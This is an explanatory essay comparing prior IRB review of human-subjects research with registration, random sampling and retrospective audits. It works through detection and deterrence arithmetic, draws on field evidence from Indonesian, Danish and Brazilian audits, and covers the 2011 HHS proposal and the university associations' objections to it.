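# Retrospective audit and random sampling as alternatives to prior approval of research

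## Approval before research and checking afterwards

In prior review, a reviewer examines a research plan and must approve it before work may begin. For research on people in the United States, the reviewer is an institutional review board (IRB), a committee usually based at a university or hospital. In a retrospective audit, an auditor uses records of what the researchers did to examine research that has already begun or finished. Auditors rarely have time to examine every project, so proposals for retrospective audit often include random sampling. The auditor picks projects by chance, so researchers cannot know in advance which ones will be audited.

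Suppose a sociologist with a federal grant wants to ask 500 hospital nurses about night shifts, sleep and the mistakes they make when tired. The nurses are all adults, and the questionnaire takes ten minutes. She wants to write to them again after six months, so she will keep their email addresses with their answers.

That last detail determines how the present system handles her study. The Common Rule is the main federal regulation on research with human subjects, and the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) and most other federal agencies that fund such research follow it. It exempts surveys from ordinary review if nobody can readily identify the respondents from the data, or if a leak could not reasonably harm them. Her survey fails both tests, since a leaked list of nurses who admitted to errors could get some of them fired. Under the current wording in HHS's *Unofficial Revised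 Common Rule Regulatory Text* (2018), an IRB must therefore check her privacy arrangements before she starts. She sends the board her questionnaire, the text that explains the study to the nurses and a plan for storing the addresses, and waits for a reply. One experienced board member can do the review, and may ask her to keep the addresses in a separate encrypted file. If so, she revises the plan and waits again. She sends the first email when the approval arrives.

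Under a system like the one HHS suggested in *Human Subjects Research Protections* (2011), the same sociologist reads the criteria, concludes that her survey of competent adults belongs in the low-risk category, files a form of about one page with her university and starts that afternoon. She must follow rules on data security, but nobody checks beforehand that she does. Her study will probably never be sampled for audit, but it may be some months later, and an auditor may then ask to see her records.

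Prior review protects the nurses by having someone read the storage plan, though quite possibly nobody will ever look at the laptop. Retrospective audit replaces that reading of the plan with some chance that someone will look at the laptop.

### How prior review arose

The American requirement for prior review began as a condition of funding. On 8 February 1966 the Surgeon General, William Stewart, announced that the Public Health Service would fund no clinical research on human beings unless the applicant's institution showed how a committee of the investigator's colleagues would review his judgment in advance. The committee had to consider the subjects' rights and welfare, how the investigator sought their consent, and the risks and potential medical benefits. By July the policy covered all the Service's research, training and demonstration grants, according to *Surgeon General's Directives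 on Human Experimentation* (Stewart, 1966). A clarification in December confirmed that it also covered the social sciences, including questionnaires, so the nurse survey would have needed a committee even then. The clarification conceded that a large range of social science research involved no personal risk to anyone.

Scandals were the immediate cause of the move to prior approval. In *The Institutional Review Board and Beyond*, Edgar and Rothman (1995) cite several exposures from the 1960s, including the injection of cancer cells into senile and debilitated patients at a Brooklyn hospital and an article by the physician Henry Beecher describing 22 ethically dubious studies. Officials at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the research arm of the Public Health Service, feared that Congress would cut their funds, so they acted first.

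They left the reviewing to the institutions partly because of scale. The Service made about 32,000 grants in fiscal 1966. Confrey, the NIH official who ran the grants division, thought it infeasible for the federal government to oversee the ethics of tens of thousands of projects, and doubted that doing so would be proper. The policy did tell institutions to maintain "surveillance" of approved work, but Confrey, in *PHS Grant-Supported Research With Human Subjects*, called that word "probably unfortunate" and explained that nobody intended institutions to police their staff. From the beginning, then, the system put most of its effort into reviewing plans and rather little into checking how researchers carried them out.

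The Tuskegee study, which led Congress to turn a grant condition into law, was still running at the time. From 1932 to 1972 the Public Health Service monitored 600 poor Black men at Tuskegee, Alabama, of whom 400 had syphilis, according to UMKC's *History of Research Ethics*. The men did not know that they were research subjects. Those with syphilis went untreated, although an effective treatment had been in wide use since the mid-1940s, according to the summary accompanying Schlager Group's *Final Report of the Tuskegee Syphilis Study ad Hoc Advisory Panel 1973*. A *New York Times* article exposed the study in 1972, and the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, regard the aftermath as perhaps the strongest push towards a uniform system. Congress passed the National Research Act in 1974. From then on, according to CDC's *Effects on Research*, researchers funded by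 the federal health department had to obtain voluntary informed consent and submit their studies to an IRB. More than a dozen other departments and agencies adopted the same policy in 1991, so it became known as the Common Rule. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Federal Policy for the Protection of Human Research Subjects (Common Rule)* (2026), it stayed virtually unchanged until a major revision in 2017, which took general effect in January 2019.

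### The three levels of review

How much review a study gets depends mainly on whether it exceeds "minimal risk". Under the Common Rule, a study poses minimal risk if the harm or discomfort it might cause is no more likely or severe than what people ordinarily face in daily life or in routine physical or psychological examinations.

Studies above that line go to the full board. An IRB has at least five members, including one whose main concerns lie outside science and one with no other tie to the institution. To approve a study, a majority of the members, including the non-scientist, must attend the meeting, and a majority of those present must vote for it. The board can also require changes or reject the study.

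Expedited review is for studies that pose no more than minimal risk and use only procedures on a list that HHS publishes. The board's chair or another experienced member can approve such a study alone, but only the full board can reject it. The regulation forbids starting a study before it is approved, whether it goes through expedited or full-board review.

Exempt research is low-risk work in categories that the Common Rule frees from ordinary IRB review, such as anonymous surveys, comparisons of teaching methods and taste tests of wholesome food. A few kinds, including the nurse survey, still need a limited review of privacy or consent. The rule doesn't require researchers to wait before starting the rest, but many universities make them wait until somebody else confirms that the exemption applies. HHS acknowledged in 2011 that this delay was the institutions' own practice.

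The exempt category has been growing. The medical writer Kusterbeck reports an analysis by Min-Fu Tsan, a research scientist in Richmond, Virginia, of just over a hundred Department of Veterans Affairs facilities between 2016 and 2024. The number of exempt studies rose by 259% after the revised rule took effect. Tsan also tracked five measures of how well the facilities protected their subjects. Two did not change and three got worse, including failures to obtain required consent. Because the analysis only compares the periods before and after the rule, and the pandemic fell within those years, it cannot show that lighter review caused the decline. HHS's *Statement of Regulatory Priorities for Fiscal Year 2026* lists further exemptions for low-risk research among the changes under consideration.

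### The parts of a retrospective regime

An exemption by itself only removes a check. A system that replaces that check with a later one needs six parts, and the sociologist's study shows what each part does.

The researcher begins by classifying her own study as low-risk. If somebody else had to classify it first, she would again have to wait before starting. The weakness of self-classification is that she has an interest in choosing the low-risk category, because it lets her start immediately.

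Registration means filing a short notice that a project exists, without waiting for approval. It gives the auditor a list to sample from. Without a list, the auditor can sample only the studies they happen to have heard of, and researchers can avoid attention by keeping quiet about their work. Even with a good register, sampling will not find unregistered studies, so an auditor who worries about these has to compare the register with other sources, such as grant records or published papers.

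The log is a record that the researcher keeps during the work and an auditor can inspect later. For the nurse survey, it might include dated versions of the questionnaire, the wording of the consent request, any complaints, and where the address file was stored and who opened it. If she keeps no log, the auditor has to rely on an account she writes from memory, knowing that she will be audited.

The audit rate is the share of projects audited in a given period, so an auditor who examines 50 of 1,000 registered studies in a year has an audit rate of 5%. Selecting projects at random matters as much as the rate, because researchers who can predict when they will be audited can limit their care to those years, and an auditor who chooses freely may avoid auditing powerful colleagues.

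The audit compares the records, or the work, with the rules. Without it, forms accumulate in the register and nobody reads them. The final step is the sanction, which gives a bad finding some consequence. It can be as mild as retraining or an order to send the study to an IRB, or as severe as the loss of funding. Edgar and Rothman describe a case at George Washington University in which investigators carried out an experiment related to human cloning and only afterwards obtained IRB approval, from a board that did not know the work was already done. When the board found out, it made them withdraw an abstract of their findings. They lost credit for the result, but the experiment had already taken place. If violations have no consequences, conscientious researchers will still correct their mistakes, but the others will soon learn that an audit can lead to nothing worse than a critical letter.

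### Kinds of audit

A for-cause audit follows a signal, such as a complaint, an injury or a newspaper story, while a random audit needs no suspicion. The federal office that oversaw IRBs in the 1990s relied on for-cause audits. According to Edgar and Rothman, it had no money to examine the boards regularly, investigated when it heard of a case through the institution, the press or word of mouth, and made only ten site visits in 1994. For-cause audits send scarce auditors where trouble is likely, but they miss violations that nobody notices and reveal little about how common violations are. If the sociologist keeps her address file on an unprotected laptop, no nurse will complain until the file leaks. A random audit could find the problem earlier, and a large enough random sample would also let auditors estimate how many other registered studies have it.

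Audits also differ in what the auditor examines. In a check on paperwork, the auditor reads the form and the file and asks whether the study is in the right category. Most audits under the 2011 plan would have checked only this, and the sociologist would pass one even if she left the laptop unlocked on her desk. In a check on conduct, which takes far more time, the auditor examines how she stores the data, or telephones some of the nurses and asks what she told them. Prior review has the same gap, because approving a consent form does not show a board what the researcher says to patients. The Common Rule gives IRBs authority to observe the research and the consent process, or to send someone else to do it, but Edgar and Rothman found that boards rarely did either. One board required a member to be present every time a researcher with a notoriously casual attitude sought consent, which caused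 such long delays that he left the institution within months.

The third difference is whether an audit replaces prior review or is added to it. Edgar and Rothman wanted IRBs to keep approving studies while an NIH office audited a sample of them and interviewed the subjects. Under the 2011 plan, audits would replace prior review, but only for low-risk research. Results from one arrangement do not necessarily apply to the other. Violations that auditors find in approved clinical trials occurred in studies that a committee had already read and perhaps improved. Unreviewed studies might have more violations, or fewer if they are mostly short questionnaires.

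### Misclassification, detection lag and irreversible harm

Misclassification is placing a project in a lower-risk category than the rules allow, by mistake or on purpose. Suppose the sociologist decides to give half the nurses a sleeping pill and still registers the study as a survey. An IRB that read an honest plan would stop her before anyone took a pill, though a dishonest plan could get past an IRB or an auditor. An auditor would discover the error only if the study was in the sample, and by then the nurses might have been taking the pills for weeks.

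The weeks in that example are the detection lag, the time between a violation or harmful event and its discovery by someone able to act on it. Sampling at fixed intervals causes some lag even for the studies the auditor picks. For the others, the lag lasts until somebody complains, which may never happen. At Tuskegee, the officials in charge knew all along that the men were not being treated. The lag was more than 25 years, counting from the mid-1940s to the newspaper report that brought the matter to public attention.

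A long delay before an audit matters little if the only problem is a wrong form, which can be corrected a year later. It matters far more if the research causes irreversible harm, which no later correction, penalty or compensation can undo. The deaths of the men whose syphilis went untreated are the clearest case, but smaller studies can also cause such harm, for example by leaking a list of names. A penalty may make the next researcher more careful, but it comes too late for the people in the first study. Prior review has a chance of preventing the harm if the reviewers foresee it.

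IRBs also have a limited scope. The Common Rule covers living individuals about whom a researcher obtains information or biological samples, and under it boards should not consider the possible long-range effects of applying the knowledge gained. An experiment on how an AI system behaves on a computer network may have no human subject in this sense. In that case no IRB has to review it, even if an error could affect people with no connection to the laboratory. As with the nurse survey, somebody has to decide whether registration, good records and a later check can replace prior approval. That decision is harder when the first violation could do irreversible harm.

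## How sampled audits detect and deter violations

Predicting how many violations a random audit will find is mostly arithmetic. It is harder to predict how many violations the prospect of an audit will prevent, because that depends on how likely researchers think they are to be caught and what they stand to gain from a violation. The best evidence on deterrence comes from economists' studies of randomly assigned audits of road building, tax returns and local governments, and these findings need some adapting before they apply to research.

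### What 100 audits find

The numbers in this example are illustrative. Researchers at a group of universities register 2,000 studies as low-risk in a year, including the sociologist's nurse survey. Sixty of these, or 3%, should have gone to an IRB but were misclassified. An auditor draws 100 of the studies at random, so the audit rate is 5%. We assume for now that she recognises every misclassified study she opens.

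On average she will find three, because 5% of 60 is three. Luck moves the number around, but in more than nine years out of ten she will find between one and six. In a little under 5% of years she will find none. To see why, consider a single draw, which has a 97% chance of landing on a correctly classified study. The chance that all 100 draws do so is about 0.97 multiplied by itself 100 times, or 4.8%. (It is 4.4% if one allows for the fact that she never draws the same study twice.)

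So 100 audits are quite a good way to learn that the register has a problem of this size, but a poor way to remove it, since about 57 of the 60 misclassified studies continue unchanged. The audits are also unlikely to stop any particular study. If one of the 60 is the sleeping-pill version of the sociologist's survey, it has a 95% chance of staying out of the sample, however many other bad studies the register contains. The auditor would need to open 1,900 files to have a 95% chance of drawing it.

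A bigger audit budget does not necessarily make a dangerous study more likely to be caught if the register grows too. An auditor who examines 1,000 studies chosen at random from 100,000 can estimate the overall fault rate rather precisely, because precision depends on the number of audits. Each dangerous study still has a 99% chance of going unexamined, since only 1% of the register is audited.

Repeated sampling somewhat raises the chance of catching a violation. If the auditor makes a fresh draw each year, a study that stays on the register for five years has a 23% chance of being drawn at least once. Random sampling is more likely to catch a researcher who habitually misclassifies studies than one who does so once. If a researcher registers four misclassified studies a year, the auditor has a 19% chance of drawing at least one of them in the first year and a 64% chance over five years.

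The calculations above assume that the auditor recognises every misclassified study she opens. If she recognises only half of them, she will find 1.5 a year on average, and the chance that she finds none rises to about 22%. The sleeping-pill study then has a 97.5% chance of going undetected.

### What a clean audit proves

Suppose an auditor checks a sample of 100 files and finds no faults. This puts an upper limit on the university's likely fault rate, but doesn't prove that all its researchers follow the rules. By the rule of three, if *n* audits find no faults, the true fault rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at 95% confidence. For 100 files, that is about 3%.

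If a share *p* of all studies has a fault, the chance of drawing *n* clean ones in a row is (1 − *p*) to the power *n*. The ceiling is the value of *p* at which this chance is 5%, because a clean run would be even less likely at any higher rate. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3, and for small *p* the logarithm of (1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so the ceiling is about 3/*n*. The approximation is good once *n* is above 30 or so.

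For 100 clean audits the ceiling is 3%, or 60 studies in a register of 2,000, so a clean report is just about compatible with the situation in the example. Lowering the ceiling to 1% would take about 300 clean audits.

The estimate is also uncertain when the auditor finds some faults. If she finds three in 100 studies, her best estimate is 3%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.6% to 8.5%, or from about a dozen studies to about 170. If she finds six one year and two the next, she can't tell whether the researchers improved. The upper limit also applies only to faults that her method would reveal, so she can't use a hundred clean paperwork checks to put a limit on how common careless data storage is.

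### The deterrence condition

If sampling finds only three violations in 60, most of the case for it has to rest on deterrence. The usual starting point is the economist Gary Becker, who treated offenders as people weighing a gain against a risk in *Crime and Punishment* (Becker, 1974), an essay that first appeared in 1968. In its simplest form, the condition for deterring a violation is

*p* × *F* > *g*

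where *p* is the probability of detection, *F* is the penalty and *g* is what the offender gains. At a 5% audit rate *p* is at most 0.05, so the penalty must exceed 20 times the gain.

The sociologist might avoid a three-week wait by calling a risky study a survey. To deter her, the penalty would then have to be worse for her than a 60-week delay. If the auditor recognises only half of all misclassified studies, the multiple rises from 20 to 40. If the university then punishes only half of the researchers whom the auditor reports, it rises to 80. The *p* in the formula is therefore the probability that a violation is sampled, recognised and punished.

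Becker pointed out that an authority can spend less on detection and keep the expected punishment the same by raising the penalty. This can help a university with one auditor only up to a point, because the harshest penalty it can impose is ending someone's career there. When the possible harm is very large, that may not be enough. Colleagues on a disciplinary panel will also hesitate to end a career over a wrong box on a form, so raising the penalty may make the panel less likely to impose it. People who enjoy taking risks also respond more to the likelihood of punishment than to its severity.

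The formula also applies to a researcher who knows she is breaking a rule. One who misreads the criteria and honestly believes her study is low-risk doesn't expect an auditor to find a violation, so she gives little thought to a larger penalty. It may lead her to read the criteria twice, or to send everything to the IRB to be safe, which would bring back the queue that registration was supposed to shorten. If 50 of the 60 misclassifications are honest mistakes, doubling the penalty would mainly deter the other ten. A clearer form, or a phone call from the auditor explaining what went wrong last time, would probably do more to prevent the 50 honest mistakes.

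### Risk-weighted sampling

In risk-weighted sampling, an auditor still draws studies at random but draws more heavily from groups where she expects problems. Suppose she can flag 400 of the 2,000 studies, perhaps because earlier audits found faults in the same departments, and 40 of the 60 misclassified studies are among them. She assigns 80 of her 100 audits to the flagged group.

| Sampling | Studies | Misclassified | Audits | Expected finds | Chance a given study escapes | Penalty needed |
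|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 2,000 | 60 | 100 | 3 | 95% | 20 × gain |
| Weighted, flagged group | 400 | 40 | 80 | 8 | 80% | 5 × gain |
| Weighted, all others | 1,600 | 20 | 20 | 0.25 | 98.75% | 80 × gain |

The same 100 audits now find about eight violations instead of three, and a much milder penalty is enough to deter violations in the flagged group. But control is weaker among the unflagged studies. If 20 audits there found no violations, that would still be compatible with a fault rate of nearly 14%, or more than 200 studies, so the auditor would be unlikely to notice if she had flagged the wrong departments.

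Researchers may also learn what triggers a flag. Someone who describes a drug trial as a survey on the form will escape a flag based on that form. Flags based on information that the researcher does not supply, such as the funder or past audit results, are harder to evade. It also seems sensible to keep some audits purely random, to test how well the flags work.

### Village roads in Indonesia

Becker's condition predicts that people will cheat less when an audit becomes more likely. *Monitoring Corruption* (Olken, 2007) tested this in 608 villages in East and Central Java, each about to surface a dirt road with a government grant, typically of about $8,800. The government's audit agency normally examined about 4% of such projects. Olken randomly chose subdistricts in which villages were told, after receiving their allocation but before starting construction, that the agency would certainly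 audit them. There were 283 villages in this group, and the other 325 had the usual small chance of an audit.

Olken measured theft independently of the auditors. After the villages had finished building, his engineers dug ten holes in each road to estimate how much sand, rock and gravel it contained, and other surveyors found out local prices and wages. He used this information to estimate what each road had really cost, then compared that with what the village claimed to have spent. Some sand always blows off the truck, so he also had four short test roads built to learn how much material disappears when nobody steals any.

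In villages with the usual 4% chance of an audit, 27.7% of reported road spending was missing, compared with 19.2% in villages certain to be audited. This difference narrowly missed the conventional threshold for statistical significance, and one way of analysing the data cut it to under five percentage points. Including culverts and other side projects gave a clearer difference of about nine points. Olken concluded that the audits reduced missing spending by about eight points, or some 30% of its level in villages with the usual chance of an audit.

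The threat of an audit seems to have produced the effect. The engineers took their measurements before the final round of audits, and villages that auditors had already visited during construction did no better than villages that were only expecting them. This is encouraging for research, since an audit after a study ends might still affect how people conduct it.

Villages in the comparison group had a 4% chance of an audit, close to the 5% in the register example, and more than a quarter of the money still went missing. Every village faced some risk of an audit, so the experiment did not measure the effect of a 4% chance compared with none. The improvement came from raising the rate to 100%, so a university that adopts a 5% rate shouldn't expect the same effect.

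Even when an audit was certain, almost a fifth of the spending remained unexplained. Auditors reported some fault in 90% of the villages they visited, mostly breaches of procedure. In half the villages the expenditure ledger was not in order, and in 38% officials had not followed the tendering rules. A missing receipt is suspicious but rarely proves theft, and the authorities seldom prosecuted village officials. Instead, an auditor read out the results at a public village meeting. Every village in this group was certain to be audited, but officials were not certain to face a punishment that mattered to them. The audits had their greatest effect where the village head was due for re-election within two years, and there Olken estimated that only about 6% of spending went missing.

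J-PAL, a research network that runs trials of anti-poverty policies, reports in its summary *Combating Corruption in Community Development in Indonesia* that many people considered the audit agency itself corrupt. Even so, villages that scored better on the auditors' administrative checklist had less money missing by the engineers' measure. A score one standard deviation higher went with 5.5 percentage points less. This gives some support to paperwork checks, which are cheap. Messy files may be a reasonable guide to where auditors should look harder, though they do not prove misconduct.

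The audits may have shifted some of the cheating into hiring for the roads, which the auditors did not check. In audited villages, relatives of the project head were 14 percentage points more likely to get paid work on the roads; the average for all households was 30%. Olken thought nepotism had probably replaced theft, though he could not rule out that officials hired relatives because they trusted them to work well. Similarly, auditing only a research project's consent forms might improve the forms but not data security.

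In the same experiment, Olken also tried helping villagers complain, as an alternative to using auditors. In some villages his team handed out hundreds of invitations to the meetings where officials accounted for the money, and in others it added anonymous comment forms. Attendance rose by about 40%, but the overall effect on missing spending was small and could have been due to chance. The invitations did reduce missing wages, probably because workers came to the meetings to defend their own pay. Nobody had the same personal reason to check how much gravel was delivered. For-cause audits of research also depend on complaints, so they are probably biased in the same way towards faults that affect someone personally.

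### Tax returns in Denmark

Tax authorities have used sampled audits for decades, and Denmark's let economists randomise them. Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues (*Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?*, 2011) drew a representative sample of more than 40,000 income tax filers. Auditors thoroughly examined half of them and deliberately left the other half unaudited. The next year, the authority sent letters threatening an audit to randomly chosen people in both halves. The experiment could therefore measure how much tax people had been evading and test whether an audit, or just the threat of one, changed what they reported afterwards.

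Both the audits and the letters led people to report more of the income they declare themselves, such as earnings from self-employment. Neither changed the figures for income that employers and banks report directly to the authority, because people evaded almost no tax on it. *Evidence from a Tax Audit Experiment in Denmark* (2010), a digest from the NBER, the American economics institute that circulated the working paper, summarises the conclusion that rich countries have little tax evasion mainly because third-party reporting makes cheating difficult, and less because people are morally reluctant to cheat.

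If a Danish employee understates her salary, her tax return contradicts a figure the authority already holds, so a computer can find the discrepancy without an auditor. The probability of detection, *p* in Becker's formula, is close to 1 for her and much lower for a plumber who takes cash. Audits changed behaviour only where *p* had been low and people had opportunities to cheat.

*Improving quality of preclinical academic research through auditing*, a feasibility study of laboratory audits, describes science as still based largely on trust among scientists. An auditor who examines a researcher's form and log is checking a self-reported account, and a dishonest researcher can make the two documents agree.

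### Brazil's audit lottery

Brazil has a longer record, with audit rates closer to those a research regulator could afford. In 2003 the federal comptroller's office began choosing municipalities by public lottery, held alongside the national lottery draw, and auditing their use of federal money. By February 2015 it had carried out 2,241 audits in 1,949 municipalities. After each draw it sent 10 to 15 auditors to each selected town for one or two weeks to read accounts and visit building sites, and it published their report online. The average chance of selection was 1.3% per lottery, but most years had several lotteries, so the chance over a mayor's four-year term ranged from 8.6% in the state of Minas Gerais to 26.4% in Rio de Janeiro.

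Because the lottery sometimes picked the same town twice, *Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?* (Avis, Ferraz and Finan, 2017) could compare previously audited towns with towns facing their first audit in the same round. The lottery had randomly decided which towns were audited earlier, so a difference between the two groups should reflect the earlier audit. The previously audited towns had about 8% fewer corrupt acts, such as payments to firms that existed only on paper.

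A past audit does not by itself make another more likely, so its lasting effect is a little surprising. Avis and colleagues think mayors were learning about the risk. The number of lotteries varied from one to seven a year, so nobody could be sure of the future risk, and an audit in a mayor's own town or a neighbouring one was evidence that the threat was real. Consistent with this, each additional audited neighbour reduced corruption by 7.5% in towns with an AM radio station, while neighbouring audits had no detectable effect in towns without local media. Deterrence depends on how likely people think an audit is, which can only change if they hear about audits.

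Mayors may instead have learned to hide corruption better. The study counts only what auditors found, so better concealment would look like a drop in corruption. Avis and colleagues tested for this and found no support for it, but they had no physical evidence like the holes Olken's engineers dug in the road, so Olken's measure is more convincing on this point.

An audit raised a town's chance of later legal action, meaning a police crackdown or the conviction of the mayor, by about 20%, with the effect concentrated in towns within reach of a court. Using a statistical model of the mayors' choices, the three economists attributed 72% of the fall in corruption to fear of legal consequences. In the same model, raising legal penalties by 10% would reduce corruption by about 10%, and raising the audit probability by 10% would reduce it by 9% to 15%, depending on whether the mayor could stand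 for re-election. These are simulations, but they do not suggest that a regulator can rely on severe penalties and neglect the audit rate.

The Brazilian data are especially useful for studying honest mistakes because the auditors classified every fault as either corruption or mismanagement. Mismanagement included faults such as badly completed documents and poor storage of food supplies. Earlier audits had no detectable effect on mismanagement. The estimated reduction was about 2%, with a margin of error several times larger. Becker's condition roughly predicts this, since few people gain anything from filling in a form badly.

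A separate trial in Brazil tested a warning rather than a past audit. In May 2009 the comptroller's office told 120 municipalities that it would audit 30 of them a year later, which raised their annual risk of an audit by about 20 percentage points. Zamboni and Litschig (2018) report in *Audit risk and rent extraction* that the share of procurement processes with evidence of corruption fell by about 15 percentage points. They found no evidence that the quality of basic health care changed, or that cash transfers were more or less likely to go to eligible families. One plausible reason is that people who profit from rigged contracts can decide to stop, while a clinic may be badly run without anyone choosing or profiting from it.

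Random selection may matter too. Avis and colleagues contrast the Brazilian lottery with Puerto Rico, where municipalities could predict their audits. Bobonis, Cámara Fuertes and Schwabe found that audit reports published there just before an election reduced corruption only briefly. The effects of elections and predictability are hard to separate in that case, but a brief reduction is what one would expect if mayors behaved well only when they knew an audit was coming.

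### From missing money to research violations

Nobody has run an experiment like Olken's on research ethics, so the closest evidence is a simulation. Barnett, Zardo and Graves (2018), in *Randomly auditing research labs could be an affordable way to improve research*, modelled 100 laboratories that compete by publishing. In the model, careless laboratories publish more and so produce more "child" laboratories that copy their habits. Without audits, quality collapsed in nearly every run. When auditors examined 1.35% of papers, 71% of runs avoided the collapse, and at 1.94% the share rose to 95%. Auditing NIH-funded papers at the higher rate would cost about $15.9 million a year.

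Those audit rates are strikingly low, but they depend heavily on the model's assumptions. One audit in three led to the laboratory's removal, a far heavier penalty than most universities would consider. The model also assumed that every audited laboratory, and the laboratories connected to it, would take more care afterwards, which produced most of the benefit. Barnett and colleagues say that only a trial can show whether real scientists would react this way.

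An auditor could accurately report that nearly all research is faulty or that hardly any is, depending on what counts as a fault. One group of researchers checked 67 clinical trials in leading medical journals and found that 86% reported different outcomes from the ones in their original plans. A review of 1,286 trials found a design feature with a high risk of bias in 43%. By contrast, only about 0.7% of cell biology papers used a contaminated cell line.

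Missing money is easier to audit than the risk of harm from a leak. If a village received 80 million rupiah and built a road worth 60 million, people can dispute the estimate but not what counts as missing money. Whether a leak could "reasonably" harm the nurses is a matter of judgment, and two competent auditors might disagree.

Such disagreement can lead to false accusations, which the deterrence formula leaves out. Suppose that the auditor in the register example wrongly faults 5% of correctly classified studies. Her sample of 100 contains about 97 of these, so she will make nearly five false accusations a year, compared with three correct findings. If each carried a penalty of 20 times the gain, even researchers who followed every rule would have good reason to fear the audit. Severe penalties are therefore easier to justify for violations that leave little room for argument, such as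 failing to register a study, keeping no log or lying on the form. A correction and an explanation make more sense for a borderline classification.

The Danish results suggest that universities could catch some violations without sampling, by using records kept by someone other than the researcher. In the sleeping-pill case, the sociologist's log may mention only questionnaires, but she had to get the pills from a pharmacy and pay for them from her grant account. A university that routinely compared purchases with its register could check all 2,000 studies for that discrepancy, and might find hers when the order went through.

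## The 2011 US plan to register low-risk studies and audit a sample

The United States probably came closest to replacing prior review with registration and random audits in July 2011, when HHS published an advance notice of proposed rulemaking on the Common Rule. Agencies publish such notices to collect opinions before drafting a rule, so nothing in it was binding. HHS asked the public 74 questions, on subjects from consent forms to trials at several hospitals. Questions 14 to 22 were mainly about the plan for low-risk research.

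HHS wanted a change partly because critics said that IRBs spent too much time on harmless studies and had too little left for dangerous ones. It divided the risks of research into physical, psychological and informational risks, the last being harm from the misuse or disclosure of what a researcher knows about someone. HHS doubted that IRBs were the right bodies to guard against informational risks, because most unauthorised disclosures of identifiable health information by researchers came from poor data security, and it was not convinced that IRB members had much expertise in that.

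It therefore considered making researchers who collect or use identifiable data follow fixed security standards modeled on HIPAA, the 1996 law whose rules protect patients' health records. Researchers would encrypt their files, limit who could open them, record who did, and notify people after a breach. IRBs would then stop assessing informational risk, and the level of review a study needed would depend only on its physical and psychological risks.

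So HHS did not expect registration and audits to replace everything an IRB does. Under the plan, the sociologist with the nurse survey would have to encrypt her address file, as the rule required of everyone, so no board would need to ask her for a storage plan. The audits would be in addition to this requirement.

### Which studies HHS would have excused

HHS proposed calling these studies "excused" because they would skip IRB review but would still have to follow the data standards and, in some cases, rules on consent. It also asked whether "registered" might be a better word. The category would include the six kinds of research that were already exempt, and HHS was considering adding several more.

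The largest addition was surveys, interviews, focus groups and educational tests with competent adults. Researchers could ask about anything and keep the respondents' names. HHS would delete the two tests that the nurse survey fails, which are whether respondents can be identified and whether a leak could harm them.

HHS was less sure about mild behavioural experiments, such as asking people to watch a video or solve a puzzle and then answer questions. It also wanted to excuse research on data and biological specimens collected for another purpose, even if names were attached. Some of this research would need written consent, but a patient could give it once, on a general form covering all future studies. Researchers who planned to give people their individual results would not qualify.

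The rule for surveys is easy to apply because a researcher usually knows whether her respondents are competent adults. But it applies whatever the survey is about. In Question 16, HHS asked whether to exclude surveys on emotionally charged topics, such as sexual abuse, from the rule, and who would decide which topics those were. This exception would protect some people better, but researchers would have to make a judgment call before they could classify their own work.

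### From the form to the audit

The one-page registration form would include basic details such as the principal investigator's name and the purpose of the study, and researchers could start as soon as they filed it. The university could look at some forms when they arrived and send a doubtful study to an IRB, but HHS expected this to happen to only a small percentage. It intended to discourage universities from thoroughly reviewing every form, before or after the study began.

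Later, the university would audit what HHS called "a small but appropriate portion" of the excused studies. In most cases the auditor would only read the registration form again and decide whether the study belonged in the category. HHS compared this to the check many universities already did to confirm that a study was exempt.

The plan kept the existing check and changed only when it happened and how many forms anyone read. If the sociologist mentions the sleeping pills on the form, anyone who reads it in October can tell that the study does not qualify, but an auditor may not read it until March. If the sociologist mentions only a questionnaire, a reader will find nothing wrong in either month. Auditing the forms can therefore catch honest mistakes, but the same reader could have caught them on the first day, and the argument for waiting is that everyone else can start sooner.

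HHS was also considering random audits of compliance with the data standards. Auditors would presumably have checked more than the form, since they can't tell from a form whether a file is encrypted. HHS described these audits only briefly and asked the public which university office should carry them out.

The plan set no penalty for misclassifying a study, though its discussion of data security mentioned unnamed "additional enforcement tools". It gave no audit rate either. The deterrence condition from the previous section depends on both the probability of detection and the size of the penalty, so nobody could have worked out whether the audits would deter misclassification. HHS presented the audits as a way to reassure universities, which could let studies start immediately if they could check that researchers were using the category properly. Deterrence does not seem to have been its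 main aim.

Three of the questions show how much was still open:

- Question 19 asked whether researchers should wait briefly after filing, perhaps for a week, so that universities could look through the forms and pull out studies that did not qualify.
- Question 21 asked whether to require audits at all, whether to fix a minimum percentage, and whether to select studies by some method other than chance.
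- Question 22 asked whether audits would protect people well enough compared with review before the start. HHS also wanted to know whether audits might prove more burdensome than the existing system, whether researchers were objective and expert enough to classify their own studies, and whether a one-page form would give an auditor enough information.

### Why the universities rejected the audits

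University associations did not want the register or the audits, even though universities complained a good deal about IRB delays. The associations did like the idea of matching review to risk, and they wanted more research to go without review.

Most major US research universities belong to the Association of American Universities (AAU), the Association of Public and Land-grant Universities (APLU) or both. The associations' joint reply, *AAU-APLU Response to ANPRM on Human Subjects Protection* (2011), states that retrospective audits "do not protect human subjects and create more problems than they ...". Most of the problems the associations listed concerned liability and workload. They asked who would be accountable for problems found in an audit, who would have to correct them, and how often universities would have to carry out audits. They also objected that universities would have to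 set up a new office procedure and keep track of studies that nobody had registered.

The two associations feared that this uncertainty would defeat the purpose of the plan, because a university that does not know what will happen after a bad audit may decide to read every form in advance. They suggested simply letting universities leave research alone if it poses too little risk to need review, rather than building a parallel system of forms and audits around it. They did think some surveys would need more care, such as those about illegal activity or those carried out immediately after a traumatic event.

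The Council on Governmental Relations (COGR), an association of 188 research universities, answered all 74 questions. Blum (2011), in *Response to HHS and OSTP on Human Subjects Research Protections*, dismissed the one-week wait in Question 19 as irrelevant because COGR opposed registration itself. On Question 21, COGR wanted universities to design their own quality checks. On Question 22, it replied that review before a study starts protects subjects in a way that a retrospective audit cannot. It argued that researchers may know the regulations less well than the IRB staff who screen studies every week. It added that universities would take the blame for researchers' errors, since the rules hold institutions responsible for a wrong exemption. It also worried that the new paperwork would lead students to do their research without telling anyone.

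COGR was right that an audit cannot protect the people in a study that has ended. But an audit can protect people in a study still in progress, and the prospect of one may make researchers more careful from the start, as it did for the village officials in Olken's road experiment. Neither reply dealt with deterrence. But a threat to reread an unspecified share of one-page forms, with no penalty, would not have deterred many people. The associations were probably right about the audits HHS had described, though their arguments do not rule out better ones.

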